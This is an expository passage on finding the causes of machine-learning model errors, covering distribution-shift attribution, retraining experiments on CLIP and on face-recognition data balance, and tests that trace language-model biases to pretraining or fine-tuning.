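Differences in accuracy between clusters can also be misleading. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across subgroups found by an algorithm, a wider spread than across groups defined by recorded attributes. But the share of patients who had the condition also ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered subgroups, which may explain part of the spread. When developers already suspect that a particular kind of input causes errors, they can check it directly. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) use a language model to pick out every example that fits a description,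 such as comments about Muslims that never use the word "Muslim".

### Why statistical bias is not training-data bias

The bias in this formula measures how well a type of model can match the best prediction of the recorded labels, not whether those labels are right. A model that perfectly reproduced the skewed ratings in Suresh and Guttag's example about job applicants would have no noise, bias or variance, but it would still be unfair to women. Chen and colleagues therefore treat historical bias in labels as outside the scope of their method.

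Training-data bias can appear as statistical bias, variance or noise. Having too few examples of a group usually raises the variance for that group, and features measured less accurately for one group raise its noise. A shortage of examples can also appear as statistical bias if the training procedure produces a rule that suits the majority whichever sample it receives. Even with flawless data, a straight-line model will have statistical bias whenever the true relation is curved.

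A labelling fault may not produce a gap between groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative before training. In datasets where the images gave little sign of a person's group, accuracy showed no statistically significant decline, probably because the model learned the correct rule from the other group. Accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group when the images did reveal group membership. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that errors can also spread to both groups when a model can't tell them apart. Someone who analysed only the gap would then miss the fault.

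### Changed inputs and changed relations

Other methods start from a drop in accuracy between training and use. People usually suspect *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The mix of inputs may have changed, the same inputs may now go with different answers, or both. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) measure how much each change contributes to the drop. Their main example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland.

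The difficulty is that one can compare the two states only for kinds of people who live in both. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared population:

1. They measure the model's error on people from each state whom it did not see in training.
2. They train a second model, the domain classifier, to guess from the features alone which state a person comes from.
3. They use its guesses as weights. A West Virginian whom the classifier could easily take for a Marylander counts heavily, and one who is unmistakably West Virginian hardly counts. They weight the Marylanders in the same way, so that both samples now represent the same mix of people. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of a kind of person x in the two states, its share of this mix is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).
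4. They measure the employment model's error on both weighted samples.

This gives four error rates: West Virginia, West Virginia weighted, Maryland weighted and Maryland. The difference between the first two is the effect of seeing more of the hard cases already present in the training data. The two weighted rates use the same mix of people, so the difference between them isolates a change in the relation between features and employment. The difference between the last two is the effect of people who were rare or absent in training.

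Cai and colleagues tested the method on three shifts they had constructed, so they knew the right answer. The first four number columns below show accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Shift | Hard but familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases | Total | Remedy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the features | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
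| Only people aged up to 25 in training, everyone in use | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 17.4 | Train on more people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged up to 25 in training, everyone in use | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

In each case the largest part was of the right kind. Standard errors in the Maryland case were about 1 point or less, so the 6.3 points attributed to a changed relation are clearly more than chance, but the two smaller parts could be close to zero.

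A "changed relation" can come from a missing feature, even if employment works the same way in Maryland. People there are better educated, and education affects employment, so if the data leaves out education, two people who look alike can have different job prospects. The method can point to this general kind of problem, but an analyst still has to guess that education is the missing feature. If nobody can find such a feature, the developers may have to collect and label new data in Maryland.

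### Shares for the parts of a causal graph

Cai and colleagues treat all the inputs as a single group. To find out which inputs matter, other researchers use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that links it to its direct causes. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of an online service whose users' activity changes. If the service now has more young users, but users of each age behave as before, the mechanism for age has changed, not the one for activity.

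In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide a loss of performance among such mechanisms. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on patients from four hospitals in the South. Their graph linked patients' age and other demographic details to vital signs, laboratory results and death. For every subset of the mechanisms, they estimated how well the model would perform in a hybrid population, where those mechanisms work as in the South and the rest as in the Midwest. For example, one hybrid has the South's age distribution, but its vital signs depend on age as they do in the Midwest.

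Nobody has data from these hybrid populations, so Zhang and colleagues reweight Midwestern patients to imitate them. To get the weights for vital signs, they train one classifier to guess a patient's region from the causes of the vital signs, such as age, and another to guess it from both the causes and the vital signs. Patients who look more Southern when the vital signs are added get larger weights. Each mechanism's contribution depends on the order in which the mechanisms change, so they calculate its Shapley value. Large graphs require approximations because they have too many combinations to calculate.

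Before the test, Zhang and colleagues had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the loss of performance shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on data from both regions combined or from the South alone, where they had only 250 patients.

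Later work applies the idea to causes that are easy to confuse. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Shapley values to estimate how much performance would change if only the annotators' instructions changed and not the scanner.

### What the calculations take for granted

The shares depend on the arrows in the graph, and the data often can't determine their direction. Suppose a program predicts a disease from a cough. If the disease causes the cough and an outbreak makes the disease more common, the error gap should be attributed to the disease. Someone who drew the arrow the other way would calculate different shares from the same records. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the whole loss was attributed to the one mechanism that had changed when the graph was correct, but it was divided between two when the arrow was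 reversed. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), which presents a related causal method, also lists sensitivity to a wrong graph among its limitations.

A similar problem affects gaps between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that whether a variable "explains" such a gap depends on the causal graph and on whether the model uses group membership. So if a gap vanishes after adjusting for age, that alone isn't enough to show that age explains it.

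Zhang and colleagues also assume that they have measured every variable in the system, and that everything found in the South occurs at least sometimes in the Midwest. The second assumption is needed because reweighting data on people under 25 cannot reproduce a population of pensioners. Cai and colleagues handle partial overlap better, because they classify the pensioners as unfamiliar cases, but their method also fails if the two populations do not overlap at all.

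Even with enough overlap, the accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the classifiers used to estimate them. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) derives the resulting error for its own method, which compares a classifier given only the inputs with one also given the labels. If their avoidable errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the estimated change in the relation between inputs and labels is off by ε₁ − ε₂. A poorly fitted first classifier can make this relation seem to have changed when only the inputs have.

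Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, ask simpler questions that don't require a detailed graph. They first test whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more accuracy than a set tolerance, either because its inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and outcomes did. If so, they test whether a change in one or a few features could account for the loss. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, the first step detected changed inputs in 94% of datasets but a changed relation in only 56%, so failing to detect a changed relation doesn't rule one out. Two standard tests did worse. The second step keeps a feature as a possible cause unless the data contradict it, so features that played no part are more likely to remain when the sample is small.

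### Why a share is not the effect of a remedy

The methods for distribution shift keep one model fixed and calculate how its errors would differ in another population. Most remedies change the model, so none of the shares of the error gap that these methods calculate measures the effect of training on D rather than D′. Learning curves come closer to measuring this effect because they involve retraining, but they vary only the amount of data.

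In Cai and colleagues' results, the loss attributed to a cause can differ widely from the amount its remedy recovers. When the training data contained only people up to 25, unfamiliar cases accounted for 17.2 points of the loss, but training on people of all ages recovered only 7. Some of the loss would probably remain whatever the training data, because most people under 25 are still in school, which makes their employment easy to predict. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, the loss was 7.5 points and reweighting gained 11. Unfamiliar cases were again the largest part of the loss. The suggested remedy for them is to collect new data, but reweighting the existing data was enough.

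A remedy can also shrink the part of the gap it targets while enlarging another. Cai and colleagues examined a network that classifies land use in satellite images and does worse on images from later years. With ordinary training, changes in the images' features accounted for the entire loss of 7.4 points. They then tried DANN, which trains the network to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier can't distinguish them. The part due to changed features fell to 1.7 points, but the part due to a changed relation between features and land use rose from zero to 5.3. The total loss was still 7.0 points, and the network was no more accurate on the new images.

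A diagnosis is more convincing when someone acts on it and the errors fall. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from a university hospital to one serving poorer patients. Their tests identified the number of emergency visits both as a changed input and as part of a changed relation between inputs and readmission, which suggested that the two hospitals might define it differently. They checked how each hospital extracted this number from its records and confirmed the difference. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant loss from changed inputs. Retraining on data from the second hospital might have hidden this fault without removing it.

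In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the features. They reproduce both on older data with known labels and estimate how much accuracy a repair would restore. Separating the two generally improved the estimates, although the faults in these experiments were simulated.

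## Retraining image models to test a suspected cause

The calculations in the last section estimate what a change might achieve. In a retraining test, developers make the change, train a new model and count its errors. The test directly measures the difference between training on D and training on D′. It takes more computation than the estimates, and it can still mislead if the two training sets differ in ways the developers did not intend.

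### Designing the test

Suppose the pedestrian detector's training set holds 100,000 images, and a check finds 4,000 dark ones in which the annotators overlooked someone. The developers suspect that these images trained the network to ignore people in the dark. Before training anything, they write down their hypothesis that the night miss rate will fall by at least 3 percentage points without the bad labels. Otherwise they might search through many measures afterwards and report whichever one improved.

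Deleting the 4,000 images removes the bad labels, but it also leaves a smaller training set with fewer dark scenes, which could raise the miss rate by itself. The developers need a control, a second training set from which they delete 4,000 correctly labelled dark images at random. Both sets then have 96,000 images and the same number of dark ones. If they chose the control deletions from the whole collection, most would be day images, and the control set would keep more dark scenes. The mislabelled scenes may also be more crowded or more dimly lit than the other dark scenes, so keeping every image and correcting the boxes would be a cleaner test.

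The developers keep the architecture, objective and length of training the same in both arms. They then compare miss rates on images that have checked labels and were not used to train the models or to decide when to stop training.

Because of seed variance, one run per arm is rarely enough. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of s points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of

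s × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63s.

If s = 1, a 3-point fall is about 4.7 standard errors, and chance is a very poor explanation for it. If s = 3, the same fall is only about 1.6 standard errors, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur more than one time in ten even if the bad labels had no effect. The developers can't know s in advance, so they have to estimate it by repeating the control arm as well as the altered one, and five runs give only a rough estimate.

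### Removing a cause and counteracting it

Suppose the developers instead buy 20,000 carefully labelled night images, and the miss rate falls from 12% to 6%. They have a good repair, but they haven't shown that the bad labels caused the misses. The new images would probably also have helped if all the original labels had been right but the training set had held too few night scenes. They might also have helped if the cause was an architecture that needs many examples to learn dark shapes.

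Developers can retrain a model after removing the suspected cause of its errors or after adding something to counteract it. If counteraction helps, that doesn't show that the errors came from a lack of whatever was added, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A cause that is only counteracted is also still present. If most of the bad labels are on images of tunnels, adding 20,000 new street scenes may leave the detector as poor in tunnels as before.

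When the suspected cause is a shortage of data, removing it is easy to confuse with compensating for some other difficulty, because both can involve adding data. The amount added can help distinguish them. Raising the share of night images in the training data to match the share of driving done at night removes the shortage. If errors fall only when night images far exceed that share, the extra images are probably compensating for another difficulty.

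### Five explanations for CLIP's robustness

One of the more thorough searches for a cause in training concerned why OpenAI's CLIP models lose less accuracy than most classifiers on unfamiliar images. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their captions, mostly by matching each picture to its own caption. It classifies a new picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On the rebuilt ImageNet test of Recht and colleagues, most classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy, but CLIP models lost only about 6. They also lost less accuracy on sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so researchers couldn't tell from this comparison alone which difference mattered.

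Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations. They first had to deal with a confounder, because models that are more accurate on the standard test usually do better on unusual pictures too. They used a measure called *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy on unusual pictures − β(accuracy on the standard test).

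Here β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. It predicts a model's accuracy on unusual pictures from its standard score, and effective robustness is the model's actual accuracy on those pictures minus the prediction.

| Suspected cause | How Fang and colleagues examined it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | Relied on earlier studies that trained on random subsets | Accuracy changed but effective robustness did not |
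| Captions during training | Trained on the same 463,622 pictures with captions and with class labels | Both kinds of model followed the ordinary ImageNet trend |
| Phrases used for classifying | Tried over a hundred variations on a finished CLIP model | Effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would from mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive objective, which rewards placing matching items close together | Tested models trained on ImageNet with several such objectives | Little or no effective robustness |
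| Choice of training pictures | Replaced ImageNet with about 15 million pictures from Flickr | Effective robustness rose, even with almost no use of captions |

The test of captions is the best designed because it changed the form of supervision without changing the pictures. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so Fang and colleagues could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. That may be too few captions to show a benefit, so they also started with CLIP's own language component, which OpenAI had trained on the full 400 million pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

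Training CLIP on the Flickr collection produces effective robustness, so the researchers then removed nearly all the language to test whether the robustness remained. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then refined it on 1.7 million of those pictures whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on the standard test and averaged 18.8% on the unusual ones. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

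That leaves the choice of pictures, which Fang and colleagues consider almost the only cause. I would be a little more cautious, because they credit the diversity of the pictures, but ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many other ways too. Their training runs were also far smaller than OpenAI's, so they could have missed a benefit of captions that appears only at full scale.

Captions contribute almost nothing to a network's robustness when the set of pictures is fixed. But as Fang and colleagues point out, using captions from the web avoids the need to label each picture by hand, which makes a large and varied collection much easier to assemble. Captions may therefore be the most useful thing on the list for an engineer who is still deciding how to collect pictures.

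### Near-copies of the test pictures

"The choice of pictures" is still a broad answer. CLIP may have done well on sketches because its training data contained near-copies of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures and captions. They found that LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test set of sketches, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

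Accuracy also rose with the similarity between the test sketches and the training data. A CLIP model classified 35% of sketches correctly when the training data contained nothing close to them, and up to 69% when it contained duplicates. This correlation doesn't show that similarity caused the higher accuracy, because sketches of common objects may be both easier to classify and more likely to have copies on the web.

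To test the idea, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million pictures, and retrained CLIP on subsets of these. They deleted the pictures most similar to the test set in one arm, the least similar in another, and a random selection in a third. Deleting the most similar pictures reduced accuracy much more than random deletion did. Deleting the least similar half of the collection did not reduce accuracy.

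These cuts removed 50 to 150 million pictures, far more than just the near-copies. For a narrower test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training pictures to the collection and found the closest ImageNet picture to each test sketch. They then deleted every LAION picture that was closer to a sketch than its ImageNet match. This removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total, and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

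Removing the near-copies lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard score would be expected to reach about 14%. Near-copies therefore account for about 5 points of the roughly 36-point advantage, leaving about 31.

The 5-point fall is unlikely to be luck, although the study gives only one accuracy for each training set. Four of its other retrained models are almost repeats of the original, because each was trained with less than 0.2% of the pictures removed, and their accuracy on sketches ranged only from 49.6% to 50.5%. The smaller training set is also an unlikely explanation, since removing duplicates had halved the collection and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

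The experiment shows that near-copies are not the main cause, but it doesn't show that CLIP could recognize sketches without training on any. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the retrained model has still seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, which together may be enough for it to recognize the sketch. Testing that would require deleting every sketch from the collection. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not attempt this, partly because it is unclear whether some images, such as photographs of tattoos, count as sketches.

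### Skin tone and hair in gender classification

The argument about biased data has been loudest in face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The set had similar numbers of men and women, and of people with darker and lighter skin. All three programs were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women or men.

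Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, investigated the accuracy gap in IBM's program. They assembled a close copy of the portrait collection and found that the program classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women correctly, and 98.5% to 99.5% of each other group. Many people suspected the training data, because the usual collections consist largely of light-skinned celebrities. Although most of the researchers worked at IBM, they could only send pictures to the program and read its scores, so they couldn't retrain it.

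Muthukumar and colleagues changed the portraits, which tests a triggering condition rather than the training data. They lightened the skin in portraits of 212 dark-skinned women, first by shifting its brightness and then by a slower method that gave more realistic pictures. The first method corrected the program's answer for 5 women and the second for 9. They concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. This seems slightly too strong, because the program had originally misclassified only about 35 of the women, so the second method corrected about a quarter of the errors, although most remained.

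Hair was the next suspected cause. The program was right for 75% of dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For light-skinned women the figures were 90% and 99.5%, so the program did worse on dark-skinned women at either length. Muthukumar and colleagues then trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One was right for 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women, a gap nearly as wide as the one for IBM's program.

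The gap can therefore arise without any information about hair. This doesn't show that IBM's program ignored hair, because a classifier trained without one cue may rely more on another. The new classifiers also took all but their last stage from existing networks.

These results don't rule out the training data as a cause. A collection with few African women also has few examples of their facial features, and a network could do badly on those features whatever the skin tone. Muthukumar and colleagues used a method that looks for the parts of a face sufficient for a classification. They found that lips, eyes and cheeks, often with make-up, were enough for a simpler classifier to label a face "woman". A collection balanced only by skin tone could still consist entirely of celebrities in make-up. Muthukumar and colleagues recommended training data that varies by profession, culture and income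 as well as ethnicity.

### Balancing men and women

Researchers have run proper retraining tests on face recognition, a different task in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Face recognition is usually less accurate for women, and the usual training sets contain more men. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested whether the imbalance causes the gap. They trained one architecture 42 times, once for each combination of seven mixes of men and women, two image collections and three training objectives. They then measured the share of genuine matches each model accepted when set to wrongly accept one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

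In one experiment they balanced each collection by removing men until men and women were equal in both people and pictures. They tested the models trained on this data on four sets of photographs, and men scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a tie at 0.01%, where training had failed. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), an earlier study led by Albiero, also found that accuracy still differed between men and women after training on balanced data.

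Balancing still had some effect. Subtracting women's scores from men's in the results of Albiero and colleagues gives a gap that was narrower with balanced data than with the full collection in 16 of the 24 combinations and wider in 7. In one combination it fell from 21 points to 10. Each combination was run only once, so the small changes mean little. The balanced sets are also smaller than the full ones, so this comparison mixes the effects of balance and size.

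Five further training sets avoid that problem because each has the same number of people and the same number of pictures. The sets range from entirely female to entirely male. These are the results for the most accurate combination of collection and objective, on photographs of white Americans.

| Women in the training set | Men's score | Women's score | Men's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% | −6.8 |
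| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.8 |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 2.7 |
| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 4.6 |

The mix clearly matters, since going from all women to all men moves the gap by more than 11 points. But the gap doesn't close at 50%. With this combination it was smallest at 75% women on all four sets of test photographs. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, that more men give the smallest gap, but its tables and conclusion agree on 75% women.)

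Training on 75% women counteracts the higher error rate for women without removing its cause. If a shortage of women in the training data were the whole cause, training on equal numbers of women and men should have closed the gap. The extra women seem to make up for some other difficulty, which might lie in the photographs, in make-up and hairstyles, or in the network's design. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

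Albiero and colleagues also ran a small test that shows how quickly retraining can rule out a wrong explanation. Their most accurate training objective failed completely on one set of test photographs when they trained on VGGFace2, the smaller collection, and they suspected that it contained too few people. They cut the larger collection down to the same number of people and retrained. The new model accepted 42% of genuine matches for men and 21% for women, so the number of people was not the problem. They then suspected wrong labels in VGGFace2 but did not test this.

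### Balancing racial groups

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, did the same kind of experiment with race. Their pictures came labelled as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. They built 89 training sets with different mixes of the four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. They measured inequality as the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero if all four are equal.

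| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the second row, in which a slight surplus of African faces reduced the inequality without lowering average accuracy. I doubt that the improvement is as large as it looks. In their other results, the variance also fell below 13.5 when the surplus went to Asian faces (11.2), Indian faces (10.5) or even Caucasian faces (11.4), the group that was already ahead. With 28% African faces, only slightly fewer than in the second row, the variance was 12.2. The balanced run seems to have been somewhat unlucky and the 30% run somewhat lucky. Repeating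 both with several seeds would show whether this is right.

Of the 89 mixes, the one in the third row gives the most equal accuracy across groups, so a developer who looked only at the variance would choose it, even though it is less accurate for every group than the balanced mix. Most of the reduction in variance comes from Caucasian accuracy falling by almost 9 points.

Gwilliam and colleagues' firmest result comes from models trained on a single group, because they repeated those experiments five times. With ArcFace, the most accurate of their four methods, the model trained on Asian faces matched Asian faces with 71.8% accuracy. The model trained on African faces reached 75.0% on the same test, and the one trained on Caucasian faces reached 76.4%. The reported spread on each figure was 0.6 points or less. So pictures of a group are not always the best training data for that group, at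 least in this collection.

Picture quality may be part of the reason. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures, while African and Caucasian faces were about the same size in both. The collection has equal numbers of people from each group, but its pictures match the test pictures better for some groups than for others, so balancing the counts can still leave this other kind of training-data bias in place.

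### Changing the network and keeping the data

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, kept the data fixed and varied the design. In 355 runs, they trained 29 architectures on gender-balanced sets of celebrity photographs, with different objectives, optimisers (the rules for adjusting the weights) and learning rates (the size of each adjustment). For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. They compared the average counts for men and women.

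The gap between men and women varied widely across designs, and the most accurate models were not reliably the fairest. Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and the gap was only 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. Dooley and colleagues then used a program to search for architectures and settings that did well on both measures. On the first collection, the resulting networks had error rates of 3% to 4% on separate test photographs. For every ordinary network with an error rate below 10%, at least one of them was both more accurate and fairer.

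The researchers retrained the finalists and the best ordinary networks with three seeds each. Some ordinary networks varied greatly from seed to seed, so part of the variation among the original 355 runs was probably due to chance.

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Their runs support only the weaker claim that design changes the gap when the data stay the same. No run varied the proportions of men and women, so the results don't show how much the data contributed, or whether the same designs would do best with another collection. Better support for the stronger claim comes from an earlier study they cite, in which untrained networks with random weights already showed similar gaps, which can't have come from training data. But the test photographs could still be harder for one group, which would produce a gap in almost any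 network.

### Balanced data as a remedy

The face recognition experiments show that balancing the numbers in a training set often helps but doesn't reliably equalise accuracy. This counts against the simple explanation that women or dark-skinned people have higher error rates just because there are fewer of them in the data. Other features of the data could still be a cause, because these studies mostly varied the number of people from each group and did not vary the lighting, the make-up or the accuracy of the labels while holding the numbers fixed. They also concern a different task from that of the commercial programs in *Gender Shades*. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii updated those programs within a year, as Dooley and colleagues mention, but an update can change the data and the design together, so it isn't a controlled test of either.

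How developers balance the data also matters. When Albiero and colleagues dropped men's pictures to equalise the numbers, their most accurate combination became slightly worse for women on three of the four tests, falling from 25.7% to 22.3% on the hardest one. The discarded pictures had evidently helped it recognise women too. Collecting more pictures of women would avoid this loss but cost more.

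Developers who want to narrow a gap should therefore tune the training mix using the architecture they intend to deploy. They can train on several mixes, with several seeds each, and compare every group's accuracy as well as the difference between groups. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding pictures of people already in the data is a cheaper option than recruiting new people. They started from 10 pictures each of 10,000 people and enlarged one racial group at a time, adding either 5 more pictures of each person already in it or the same number of pictures of new people. More pictures of the same people raised accuracy more in all but one of the comparisons, and the gains often extended to groups that had received no new pictures.

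## Retraining language models to trace behaviour to its source

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. This stage is called *pretraining*. They then shape the model's behaviour in *post-training*, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers. In later stages it may learn from comparisons between better and worse answers, or from reinforcement learning, which scores each answer and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

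When a finished model behaves oddly, developers could in principle remove the suspected data and train again, as with image models. The first obstacle is computing time. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A comparison with a dozen runs on each side would take almost half a million hours.

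Fine-tuning can hide, strengthen or undo what a model learned in pretraining, so an effect that researchers measure after one stage may be gone by the time anyone uses the model. Few companies publish their training data, so most researchers work with the handful of models whose data are public, and repeat only part of the training.

### Swapping pronouns near the end of pretraining

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of language models with everything needed to repeat parts of their training. They trained the models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, on public text in a known, fixed order and saved 154 copies of each model during training. Anyone can load one of these copies, change the text it trains on next and finish the training.

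Biderman and colleagues retrained models of four sizes, up to 6.9 billion weights, from the point where 7% of the training remained, or 21 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the remaining text they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones and changed nothing else. They also did this for the last 21% of training in the model with 1.4 billion weights. The original models served as controls. Each retrained model shares most of its training history with its original, which removes much of the random variation there would be between two full training runs.

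The researchers used two tests of gender stereotypes. In WinoBias, a model chooses the pronoun for a person in a given occupation. After retraining, all the models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest switched from favouring stereotypes to going against them. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. This rate also fell for models of every size, most clearly for the larger ones, which had started out more biased.

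The pronouns in the training text therefore affect the scores, but this doesn't show that a surplus of "he" caused the original bias. The swap replaced that surplus with an even larger surplus of "she", so it counteracted the suspected cause rather than removing it. The WinoBias scores are also ambiguous. A model that came to prefer "she" for every job would be less stereotyped about mechanics but more so about nurses, so on a test with equal numbers of each, it would score the same as a model with no preference.

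The effect was larger in larger models, which is some reason to expect it in models with more than 6.9 billion weights. But the main comparison had only one retrained model per size, and the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training. Biderman and colleagues did not settle whether the fluctuations reflected real changes in the models or an unreliable test. They also applied no post-training, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain after it.

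### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

To find out which training stage a behaviour comes from, researchers can combine different pretrained models with different fine-tuning sets. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this method to study cognitive biases, the systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists study in people. For example, people view a treatment more favourably when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Earlier work had found stronger biases in fine-tuned models than in pretrained ones, so fine-tuning seemed the likely cause.

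Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have about 7 and 11 billion weights. OLMo is usually fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 new models. Each run took five or ten days on four chips, which was short enough to allow repeats.

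They then measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts. In one pair, both prompts ask what share of a resource to allocate, but one first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. A score of 0 means the difference between the prompts has no systematic effect on the answers. Positive scores, up to 1, mean a bias in the same direction as in humans, and negative scores mean a bias in the opposite direction. These are the average scores for four of the biases.

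| Cognitive bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: the wording changes the choice | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief: a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment: owning a thing raises its value | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Status quo: the existing state seems preferable | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

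The framing and belief scores depend almost entirely on the pretrained model, but the fine-tuning set makes a large difference to OLMo's endowment score. In the status quo row, the three runs of OLMo with Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Repeated runs matter because a researcher who had trained only the third would have reported a bias in the opposite direction from the other two.

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores on all 32 biases as a point in space and used the silhouette score to measure how well the points form groups. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models lie much closer to their own group than to the other. It was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 by fine-tuning set and 0.014 at random. The pretrained model matters more than the fine-tuning set, but 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a good deal.

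Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but their measurements before fine-tuning complicate this. The belief score was close to zero in both models, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. Fine-tuning on either dataset then lowered OLMo's score and raised T5's. The two stages therefore seem to interact, with pretraining setting the direction in which a bias will develop and fine-tuning making it appear. Itzhak and colleagues allow for this by supposing that pretraining leaves a "latent bias", but nobody has observed it directly.

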